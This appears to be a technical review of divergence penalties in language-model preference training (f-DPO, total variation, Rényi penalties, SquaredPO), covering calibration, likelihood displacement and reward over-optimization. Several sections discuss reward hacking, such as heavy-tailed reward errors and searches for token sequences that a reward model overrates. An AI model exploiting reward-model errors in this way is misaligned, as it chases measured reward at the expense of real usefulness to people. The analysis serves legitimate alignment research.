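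Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answer quality on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. f-DPO did about as well as PPO with the penalty in the loss, and sometimes much better. Among the f-DPO models, Jensen–Shannon beat both reverse KL and the alpha-divergences, and the alpha-divergences did slightly better than forward KL. The standard for winning was low. In one example, the Jensen–Shannon model explained the central dogma of molecular biology by repeating the same sentence about ribosomes, and it still won because PPO's answer was wrong.

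### Reruns on the same data and on newer models

Few researchers have repeated these experiments. The closest rerun is in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, which uses the same model and dataset but has GPT-4 judge the generated replies. It also includes results for the starting model, which are missing from the original experiments. That model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

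| Model | Wins against the preferred reply | Wins against the starting model | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 | 0.096 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 | 0.145 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 | 0.139 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 | 0.123 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 | 0.088 |

(The entropy and self-BLEU values are on a different scale from those in the original experiment.)

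Forward KL stayed very close to the starting model in both quality and diversity, which supports the suspicion that most of its diversity is left over from before preference training. Jensen–Shannon again resembled DPO, with slightly lower entropy. The most interesting result is α = 0.1, which recovered nearly half of the entropy that DPO lost. Its win rate was only one point below DPO's against the preferred replies, but 7.5 points below against the starting model. The win rates are all multiples of half a point, consistent with 200 comparisons, so differences of a few points are within the noise. The α = 0.1 run also had the best win rate of four alpha values, so its result is slightly inflated by selection.

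The rerun used the same β for every loss, so poor tuning could explain forward KL's failure. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned β separately for forward KL. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 53,000 preference pairs of worked mathematics solutions, and averaged the success rate over six benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

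| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | Forward KL f-DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.0% | 28.4% | 32.8% |

With a tuned β, training with forward KL clearly improved the models. The improvement was at least half of DPO's at both sizes, and the standard deviations across four random seeds were under half a point. Forward KL's best β was 0.005, compared with 0.1 for DPO on the smaller model and 0.05 on the larger. The earlier experiments used β = 0.1, which may have been far from forward KL's best setting. Even after tuning, forward KL scored below DPO, though Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried fewer learning rates for it. They measured the average success of single samples rather than pass@k, so the experiment can't show whether forward KL's solutions were more varied.

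*AlphaPO* (2025) takes the original results as evidence that no alpha beats standard DPO on alignment, and proposes a different use for the parameter. Its reward has the same shape as the alpha-divergence slope, but it replaces the ratio u with the response's average probability per token and drops the reference policy. In tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, this method scored 29.5% and 31.6%, much closer to DPO than forward KL was. Averaging over tokens keeps the formula's input within a modest range, while u for a whole response can shrink to a hundred-thousandth. This may be why the same curve works better in AlphaPO, although removing the reference policy also changes the method in other ways.

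### The calibration bound

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Wang and colleagues asked whether staying close to the reference policy limits this damage, and gave a theorem. For KL it reads

ECE(π) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ average over prompts of 2√(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)).

The proof has three steps:

1. Write the calibration error on one prompt as Σ π(y)·∣p(y) − π(y)∣, where p(y) is the true probability that y is the right answer.
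2. Show that replacing one model with another changes this sum by at most four times the total variation distance between them.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). Four times that is 2√(2 · KL).

Any strictly convex generator gives a similar bound, because total variation must be small when the divergence is small. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer any particular divergence.

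The bound is also of little use at realistic distances. ECE lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out, and this one reaches 1 at a KL of 1/8 nat (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). Moving a two-way prediction from 50% to 75% already produces a larger KL than that. Even at a KL of 0.01 nat, the bound allows ECE to rise by 0.28. Over a 100-token response, 1/8 nat is about a thousandth of a nat per token, and preference training usually moves a model much further.

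The first step is also flawed, because the sum is not ECE. The theorem therefore holds for the sum but not for ECE. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 70% of questions and "no" for the rest, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% every time. Its ECE is zero, because its 70% answers are right 70% of the time, but the sum averages 0.42. If the model's probability for "yes" shifts to 70.1% on the questions where "yes" is right and 69.9% on the others, the KL is about two millionths of a nat and the bound is about 0.004. But if predictions are grouped by exact confidence, as in the theorem's definition, ECE rises to 0.42, because every 70.1% answer is right and every 69.9% answer is wrong.

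### Measured calibration

Wang and colleagues also measured ECE on the HH preference pairs while training Pythia 2.8B with each of the six penalties at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Calibration error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth. This fits the idea that moving away from the reference policy worsens calibration, but it would also follow if longer training simply made the model overconfident.

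A developer can't use these curves to choose a divergence, because the same β doesn't necessarily exert the same pressure under each one, and a model can get a low ECE on this task without learning anything. A model that gives every pair 50–50 odds has an ECE of zero. A forward KL model that is right 54% of the time and stays near 50% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.04, which is very low even though the model is barely better than chance. A fair comparison would first match the models on accuracy.

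Few later measurements use penalties other than KL, and most recent work on calibration changes something else about training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO causes overconfidence because it fits the probability of winning a comparison rather than the probability of the output. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports lower ECE than DPO, but achieves this by giving less weight to uncertain preference pairs. *CARE-RFT* (2026) estimates ECE in reinforcement finetuning from repeated answers to each question, and writes the training objective with a general divergence penalty.

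The most relevant test is by Slocum and colleagues, who split the reverse KL penalty into two parts and gave each its own weight. KL(π‖π_ref) equals the cross-entropy between the tuned model and the reference policy minus the tuned model's entropy, so a developer can reward entropy more without reducing the cross-entropy penalty. With unequal weights, the penalty is no longer an f-divergence, because it depends on π_ref itself as well as on the ratio u. The optimal policy under this penalty is DPO's optimal policy with each response's probability raised to a power and renormalized, which is equivalent to applying a temperature to whole responses.

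Slocum and colleagues tuned a Mistral 7B model this way and tested it on TruthfulQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions. DPO made calibration worse than it was before preference training. A higher weight on entropy made calibration better than it was before that training, at similar accuracy. They also trained f-DPO at seven alpha values as a baseline for diversity, but their calibration tests cover only DPO and their own penalty.

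Their explanation for DPO's overconfidence suggests that f-DPO's effect might depend on the divergence. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model makes its reward higher by log 4, about 1.39. With two answers equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, reverse KL multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰ and leaves the minority answer a probability of about 0.0001%. Under the same conditions, the closed-form policy for Jensen–Shannon leaves it even less, about 0.00003%, while the one for forward KL leaves it 3.5%, still far below the 20% of people who preferred it.

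## Total variation and other bounded penalties

Every penalty that f-DPO can handle leaves each response with a nonzero probability. Total variation can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, so the closed-form method does not work for it. Wang and colleagues listed total variation among the f-divergences but left it to future work.

### The best policy under total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. When it is used as a penalty with weight β, moving probability q from one response to another increases the penalty by βq, provided the first response is at or below its reference probability and the second is at or above its own. The move changes expected reward by q times the second response's reward minus the first's.

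Any probability that moves should therefore go to the top-scoring response, and moving it improves the objective only if the reward gap exceeds β. Responses that score more than β below the top one lose all their probability to it, and those less than β below it keep their reference probabilities. A response exactly β below can keep or lose its probability without changing the objective.

The optimality condition from the f-DPO derivation, r(y) − βf′(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0, gives the same answer:

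1. The best response has u > 1, where the slope is ½, so λ = r_max − β/2.
2. At u = 1 the generator has a kink, and any slope from −½ to ½ satisfies the condition. This fits every reward from r_max − β to r_max.
3. At u = 0 the slope is −½, so μ(y) = r_max − β − r(y). This multiplier can't be negative, so the reward must be at least β below the best.

Take again the three responses with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

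| Penalty strength | Best policy |
|---|---|
| β above 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| β between 1 and 2 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| β below 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

β acts as a threshold here, not a dial. With right-or-wrong rewards, only two outcomes remain. If β is above 1, the best policy is the reference policy, and if β is below 1, it never gives a wrong answer (as long as some correct answer exists).

Unlike the other penalties, total variation also doesn't keep correct answers in their reference proportions. Suppose the reference policy is wrong 40% of the time and gives each of two correct answers 30% of the time. With β below 1, every split between the correct answers from 30–70 to 70–30 is equally good.

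In *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013) solved a version of the problem with a fixed limit on total variation instead of a penalty, for general probability problems. They bound the gain in average reward by the total variation times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. They also point out that total variation, unlike relative entropy (KL), lets the new distribution put probability where the old one had none. This is useful for their purpose of allowing for errors in a probability model, but it is a drawback in a penalty meant to keep a language model near its reference.

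### Why no DPO loss follows

DPO relies on recovering reward differences from the optimal policy, but a total variation penalty makes most of them unrecoverable. For example, at β = 1.5, the policy (0, 0.3, 0.7) is optimal for rewards of (0, 1, 2), (−50, 1.9, 2) and (0.4, 0.6, 2), so the rewards can't be determined from the policy alone.

Putting the slopes into the f-DPO loss anyway would limit the margin between a preferred and a rejected response to β, 0 or −β, depending on which side of u = 1 each response is on. At β = 0.1, the model could never give a preference in the dataset more than a 52.5% probability. The margin is also constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Training starts with every response at the kink, u = 1, where the gradient doesn't exist.

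Pipano and colleagues prove that, for smooth generators, the method works only if the generator's slope falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0. Total variation's generator isn't smooth, and its slope is −½ near 0.

Reinforcement learning does not need to recover rewards, so it could use the total variation penalty. The penalty's gradient would have the effect of subtracting β/2 from the reward of every sampled response that has become likelier than under the reference policy and adding β/2 to the reward of every one that has become less likely, regardless of the size of the change. Go and colleagues train models with total variation, but they use it to move the model toward a stated target distribution.

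### What "bounded" can mean

Total variation never exceeds 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the version used here, never exceeds 1.39. Both are bounded, but that word covers three properties of the generator with different effects on the best policy:

- **f(0)** is the cost of dropping a response completely, per unit of its reference probability.
- **f′(0)** decides whether a response can reach zero. If it is minus infinity, none can.
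- **The limit of f′ at infinity**, written f′(∞), is the price per unit of probability placed where the reference policy has almost none.

Each cost is multiplied by β in the objective. Adding c(u − 1) to a generator shifts all three numbers without changing the divergence, so the table uses generators with slope zero at u = 1. For the two KL directions, these are u log u − u + 1 and −log u + u − 1. (Go and colleagues give forward KL a limit of 0 at infinity, where the table has 1, because they use plain −log u.)

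| Penalty | f(0) | f′(0) | f′(∞) | Largest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | −∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Forward KL | ∞ | −∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | −∞ | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Alpha-divergence (near reverse KL at α = 0) | 1/(1 − α) | −∞ | 1/α | 1/(α(1 − α)) |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, (u − 1)² | 1 | −2 | ∞ | ∞ |

The last column shows f(0) + f′(∞), the divergence between two distributions that don't overlap. A divergence is bounded exactly when both terms are finite, so the alpha-divergences are bounded too.

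The Jensen–Shannon penalty is bounded but never reduces a response's probability to zero, though it can make that probability tiny. For example, a response whose reward is 20β below the best keeps at most about two billionths of its reference probability.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states that, for small changes, any valid f-divergence reduces to f″(1)/2 times the variance of the ratio u. This claim is too broad because it fails for total variation, whose f has no second derivative at u = 1. Total variation equals half the average of ∣u − 1∣ however small the change.

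### How much a rare response can gain

The price at infinity explains why forward KL gave the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example about half the probability. Suppose one response has a reference probability ε and a reward Δ above all the others, which are tied. Let s be its share under the best policy. As ε shrinks toward zero, any fixed share s > 0 makes the rare response's ratio grow without limit, while the other responses all have the ratio 1 − s. Reward minus marginal penalty must be equal for all responses, so

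Δ − βf′(∞) = −βf′(1 − s).

Solving for s gives:

- **Forward KL:** s = 1 − β/Δ, if Δ is above β.
- **Jensen–Shannon:** s = 1 − 1/(e^(Δ/β) − 1), if Δ is above 0.69β.
- **Total variation:** s = 1, if Δ is above β. The equation has no solution in this case, because moving every bit of probability pays.

Below these thresholds, the share goes to zero as ε goes to zero. This always happens under reverse KL. The next table gives the calculated optimal shares for Δ = 2β.

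| Penalty | Reference probability 1% | One in a million | Approaching zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2.0% | 0.0002% | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9% | 0.0007% | 0 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 29% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Forward KL | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The alpha-divergence is exactly at its threshold here, so its share shrinks slowly, roughly as the cube root of ε.

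The order of the last three rows depends on Δ and β. Doubling β for Jensen–Shannon, to match the curvature of the KL penalties, lowers its share from 84% to 42%, which is below forward KL's. At Δ = 0.9β, a vanishingly rare response gets almost no share under total variation or forward KL, but 31% under Jensen–Shannon without the doubling. When the other responses are tied, as they are here, total variation therefore gives complete protection against a reward model that overrates a response by less than β, but it also blocks any real improvement worth less than β.

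### When reward errors have heavy tails

Reverse KL's protection is also limited. A response with probability ε under the reference model stays rare under the trained policy only while its reward advantage is well below β log(1/ε), or about 14β for a one-in-a-million response. The penalty therefore works if reward errors become exponentially rarer as they grow, but can otherwise fail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this failure by treating the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The paper proves that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL(π‖π_ref). If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies need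 not be more useful than the reference policy.

The proof raises the total probability of all responses with reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) · log(c/(t · P(reward > t))). For c = 10 and t = one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats if P(reward > t) is t^(−3), and about 10 nats if it is e^(−t).

The closed form also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is then infinite for every β. Z is therefore infinite, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

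Kwa and colleagues show that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without limit as β shrinks. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give an example in which light tails alone are not enough. In it, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then selects for large errors, and average utility returns to zero.

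Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. They also used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case on random text, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Since over-optimization also happens with reward models like these, they suspect that errors and utility depend on each other.

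They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time gains only about 0.02 in average reward, but its reverse KL from the chat model is 13.35 nats.

The bounded penalties look much worse on this example. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL penalty for the change is about 1.3, far more than the gain. The penalty would be about 0.001 under forward KL or total variation, and slightly less under Jensen–Shannon, so under all three the gain would outweigh the penalty and training would reinforce the change if the sequence ever came up.

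More generally, the growth of f′ at large u determines which rewards keep the objective bounded. If f′ levels off, as it does for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, the alpha-divergences and total variation, any reward without an upper limit makes the objective unbounded, even when the reward's tail is light. Reverse KL keeps the objective bounded for light-tailed rewards if β is large enough, and chi-squared does so for any reward with finite variance. A real reward model scores a finite set of texts, so "unbounded" here means extremely large. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise consider KL too weak and add a chi-squared term.

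Kwa and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of making the reward bounded or light-tailed. This can distort a reward whose extreme values reflect real outcomes. For example, an agent that trades stocks under a clipped reward has no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the clipping point.

### Rényi penalties

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but changes the penalty to the Rényi divergence of order a > 1, which is log(average of u^a under π_ref)/(a − 1). This divergence approaches reverse KL as a nears 1, and at a = 2 it equals log(1 + chi-squared). It is not an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of one.

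Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the rise in average reward finite if the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. This condition allows heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws such as t^(−3). Their bound stays above zero even when the divergence is zero. It rules out unlimited inflation of the measured reward, but not moderate inflation, and it does not guarantee any gain in true utility.

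The best policy under a Rényi budget has u proportional to (r − t)^(1/(a − 1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and u = 0 below it. Extreme rewards matter less under this policy because u grows as a power of the reward, not exponentially. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the truncation at t, but the truncation removes responses with low rewards.

To test the idea, they tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, against a learned reward whose tails they made heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

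A second experiment trained a model to find token sequences that a reward model scores too highly. With a KL penalty, the targeted reward model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With penalties of orders 2 and 4, the separate model's score levelled off instead of falling.

Both experiments used β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty on the same policy. Plotting reward against divergence helps only partly, because each order measures divergence differently. A stricter test would also tune β for KL, since a larger β might have prevented the collapse.

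### Total variation between updates

Recent work on language models has used total variation mainly to limit how much a policy changes in one update, rather than how far it ends up from the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a batch of responses and then often takes several training steps on them. PPO limits these steps by ignoring a token's contribution once the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

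*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that PPO's limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one restricts the wrong tokens. If a token rises from 0.01% to 1%, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If another falls from 99% to 80%, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the change, although 19% has moved. The paper's method, DPPO, bases the limit on an estimate of total variation or KL instead. The simplest version compares only the sampled token's old and new probabilities. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained more stably with DPPO than with the ratio-based baselines, and scored higher on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

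Total variation only lightly penalizes raising the probability of rare tokens, which helps here because such tokens often begin new lines of reasoning. The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. One of Qi and colleagues' guarantees subtracts up to 2T(T − 1)d² from the expected improvement when rewards lie between 0 and 1, where T is the response length and d is the largest total variation at any token. For 1,000 tokens and d = 0.01, that is about 200. A second guarantee, based on average distances, still subtracts 4 when the average is 0.001 per token.

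*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also states the update limit in terms of total variation, and notes that Pinsker's inequality allows a KL limit instead. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff with a smooth penalty, which pushes back updates that have gone too far instead of ignoring them.

None of these limits replaces a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Each compares the model with a recent version of itself, so small changes can add up. A hundred updates that each move 1% of the probability mass could raise a token's probability from near 0 to near 1.

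## SquaredPO and the exact condition for a DPO-style loss

The assumptions Wang and colleagues made for f-DPO exclude total variation, which cannot produce a DPO-style loss, but they also exclude some penalties that can. Pipano and colleagues found the exact condition a penalty must meet to produce such a loss. The condition depends only on how f behaves near u = 0 and does not require f to be convex.

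### The condition and its proof

Let f be continuous, with a continuous derivative for u > 0, and suppose f′(u) has a limit, finite or infinite, as u falls to zero. Then f yields the f-DPO loss if and only if that limit is minus infinity.

The proof has two steps:

1. The loss follows exactly when every optimal policy, whatever the rewards and β, gives every response positive probability. Otherwise, as in the earlier chi-squared example, differences in slope can fail to match differences in reward.
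2. Every optimal policy has this property exactly when the slope falls to minus infinity. To see why, take a policy that gives response i no probability, and move a small amount to i from another response j. Per unit moved, the objective changes by about r_i − r_j + βf′(u_j) − β(f(s) − f(0))/s, where s is the amount moved divided by i's reference probability. If the slope at zero is minus infinity, the last quotient falls without limit as s shrinks, so a small enough move always pays. If the quotient has a floor, a large enough reward gap outweighs it, and the best policy can put everything on one response.

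The quotient also settles cases in which f′ has no limit at zero. For example, the slope of the generator √u · sin(1/u) − sin 1 oscillates with growing amplitude as u approaches zero, but the generator still yields the loss because the quotient takes arbitrarily low values. If f(0) is infinite, no optimal policy can drop a response, so the loss follows.

### A second problem with the same loss

Pipano and colleagues choose from this larger set of usable generators by how well f guards against likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls displacement benign when probability shifts from a preferred response to others about as good, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Benign displacement is unlikely in mathematics because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026)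 lists several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

The argument starts from an odd fact about the loss. Take the original problem and apply the penalty only to responses that appear in the dataset, leaving all others free:

(average reward) − β · Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)), summed over the dataset's responses to the prompt.

For any f that meets the condition above, this restricted problem leads to the same f-DPO loss. The dataset's responses still have positive probability at the optimum, so reward minus marginal penalty is still equal across them, and the loss depends only on that equality.

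The restricted problem has very different solutions, though. Suppose f has its only minimum at u = m, with m at most 1, and some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside. Then the best policy gives each response in the dataset at most m times its reference probability, because moving any excess to the highest-reward response outside the dataset would lower the penalty without lowering the reward. For f(u) = u log u, m is 1/e, so both winners and losers fall to about 37% of their reference probability or less.

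Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) had already proved this for KL in *C2-DPO*. They pointed out that the restricted penalty can be negative, since u log u is negative for every u between 0 and 1. The objective therefore rewards making both responses less likely, whereas a full KL penalty is never negative.

Pipano and colleagues turn the result into a test, calling a generator *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at 1 or above. They present the test as necessary for avoiding displacement but say they have not shown it to be sufficient.

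### Moving the minimum without changing the loss

The test can give different results for two generators that define the same divergence and the same loss. Adding c(u − 1) to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged, and also the f-DPO loss, since the extra c in each slope cancels in the margin, but it moves the generator's minimum. For example, u log u has its minimum at 1/e and fails, while u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at 1 and passes, even though both generate reverse KL and give the DPO loss with identical gradients.

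The restricted problem does change, because its sum covers only part of the distribution. The average of u − 1 over that part need not be zero, so the extra term penalizes or rewards the total probability of the dataset's responses. The three responses used earlier, with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards 0, 1 and 2, illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the dataset compares only the first two, and β = 1.

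| Problem | Winner's ratio u | Loser's ratio u | Probability of the unseen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL penalty | 1.26 | 0.46 | 34% |
| Dataset only, u log u | 0.14 | 0.05 | 93% |
| Dataset only, u log u − u + 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Dataset only, u log u − 2u + 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 48% |

In every row, the winner's ratio is e times the loser's, and the DPO loss depends only on this factor. The winner can lose 86% of its probability, keep all of it, or gain 26%, depending on which problem the loss is taken to come from.

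The test's result therefore depends on how a penalty is written, and the same penalty can pass or fail. Any differentiable convex generator passes once f′(1)(u − 1) is subtracted, since the slope at u = 1 is then zero. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) used the same subtraction to get estimates of KL that are never negative and vary less from sample to sample. DPO's penalty can be written so that it fails or so that it passes, so failing the test does not by itself prove that a loss causes displacement.

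The restricted problem exposes a gap in the loss. Stored pairs don't determine how much probability should go to responses outside the dataset, and DPO's loss stays the same if both ratios in a pair shrink a hundredfold. The loss therefore permits displacement, but this doesn't explain why displacement happens so often in training.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give an explanation that does not depend on how anyone writes the generator. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Under very small gradient steps, the winner's log-probability changes at the rate

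a_w‖s_w‖² − a_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩,

where a_w and a_l are the weights that the loss puts on the two responses. The first term is the winner's own push upward. The second is a side effect of pushing the loser down, and it usually drags the winner down as well because the two gradients tend to point in similar directions. DPO's weights are equal, so the winner falls whenever ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is larger than ‖s_w‖².

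The formula from Chen and colleagues applies directly to f-DPO, though they do not analyze it. The weights are proportional to u f″(u), and adding c(u − 1) to f does not change f″. At the start of training, every ratio is 1, so the two weights are equal for any smooth f. Any such f-DPO loss therefore initially moves winners in the same direction as DPO, and the choice of f can matter only once the ratios have changed.

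### SquaredPO's slope

Pipano and colleagues chose f(u) = ½(log u)², which meets the exact condition and has its minimum at 1. They call the resulting loss SquaredPO. Its slope is f′(u) = log u / u, so the loss is

−log σ(β log u_w / u_w − β log u_l / u_l).

They describe SquaredPO as DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β/u. As a preferred response becomes less likely, its effective β grows, which should do more to keep its probability from falling further.

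The minimum at 1 cannot be what makes SquaredPO work, since adding u − 1 to the generator moves the minimum to 0.57 and leaves the loss as it was. The slope is a better place to look. It rises steeply from minus infinity, passes through zero at u = 1, peaks at about 0.37 when u = e, and then sinks back toward zero. The weight that an update puts on a response is u f″(u) = (1 − log u)/u:

| Ratio u | DPO | Forward KL | SquaredPO |
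|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 561 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Below u = 1, SquaredPO behaves like a stronger version of forward KL. This helps a winner whose u has dropped below its loser's, but a winner at u = 0.5 with a loser at u = 0.25 is worse off than under DPO, because the loser's weight is 2.8 times the winner's. As with forward KL, the growing margin soon stops the update. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, if the winner is at its reference probability, the preference reaches 95% confidence when the loser falls to 1/69 of its reference probability. DPO needs the loser to fall by a factor of e²⁹⁴. For a 40-token summary, each token must become about 10% less likely under SquaredPO and more than a thousand times less likely under DPO.

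Above u = e, the weights are negative. Training then pushes the probability of a preferred response back down, which caps how far it can rise, and pushes that of a rejected response further up. A model that has made the rejected response a hundred times likelier and the preferred one only e times likelier still counts as ranking the pair correctly. Rejected responses mostly become less likely during training, so they may seldom get this high, but the threshold is low for long responses. A 200-token response reaches u = e when each token becomes 0.5% likelier.

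### Too many solutions

The falling slope also means that a policy can satisfy the equations behind the loss and still be far from optimal. The exact condition guarantees only that an optimal policy satisfies these equations. The converse holds if f is convex, but a function whose slope falls is not convex.

Suppose there are only two responses, and one has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 0.1β higher than the other's. Under SquaredPO's penalty, three policies give exactly the right reward difference. The first multiplies the rare response's probability by 1.12, the second multiplies it by about 36, and the third raises it to 8.7%. The first is a local maximum of the penalized reward, the second is a local minimum, and the third is the global maximum. All three get the same loss on this pair. Training starts at u = 1, so it would probably settle near the first.

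Judged by its optimal policy, SquaredPO's penalty protects against rare errors in the reward even less than forward KL does. Because f′(∞) is zero, the optimal policy gives a vanishingly rare response a sizeable share of the probability if it has any reward advantage. With an advantage of 2β, the share is 57%. Reinforcement learning with this penalty, where the policy generates its own responses, could end up much closer to that optimum than training with the DPO-style loss.

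These effects are not noticeable near the reference policy. Schulman noted that the average of ½(log u)² agrees with KL to second order when two distributions are close. For two normal distributions, the two quantities differed by 0.2% when the KL was 0.005 and by 25% when it was 0.5.

### Results on summaries

The main experiment fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a rejected summary. After one, two and four epochs, the models summarized 512 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the starting model's. The χPO column is a baseline from Huang, Zhan and colleagues that adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty.

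| Epochs | SquaredPO wins | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% ± 0.7 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 51.8% ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 45.0% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0% ± 0.7 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 34.7% ± 1.3 |

DPO's decline is large, and SquaredPO clearly avoids it. But no method ever did much better than the model it started from. SquaredPO's best result is 51%, and the best in the table is DPO's after one epoch, so a developer who used a validation set to stop early would have done at least as well with DPO. The experiment shows that SquaredPO is safer to overtrain, but not that the extra training improves the model.

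Part of DPO's decline may come from the choice of β. Pipano and colleagues used 0.01 for every loss, a common value for DPO, and did not tune it for SquaredPO. They suggest that tuning might have closed the small gap after the first epoch. Tuning could also have helped DPO in later epochs, since at β = 0.01 its loss keeps rewarding larger gaps long after SquaredPO's flattens. Running DPO at several larger values of β would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of f and how much from the loss flattening sooner. Forward KL would be another useful baseline, because its slope has the same steep drop near zero but does not turn down at high ratios.

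The evidence on displacement is more direct. Winners still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Pipano and colleagues also tracked each winner whose probability fell in the first epoch. Under DPO, 99.63% of these kept falling in all three later epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. In a second setting, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on the UltraFeedback preference data, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. The nearly universal decline under DPO is therefore partly due to the first setting, though the rate was much lower under SquaredPO in both. The measure records only the direction of change, so a winner whose probability collapsed in the first epoch and then recovered slightly would count as a success.

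Two benchmarks also tested the one-epoch models' general chat ability. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline model, SquaredPO had a length-corrected win rate of 29.2% and DPO 29.6%. On MT-Bench, SquaredPO scored 7.924 out of 10 and DPO 7.925. Neither comparison includes the starting model, so the scores may be close because one epoch of training on summaries barely changed how the models chat. The results also don't cover the later epochs, where the two methods differed most on summaries.

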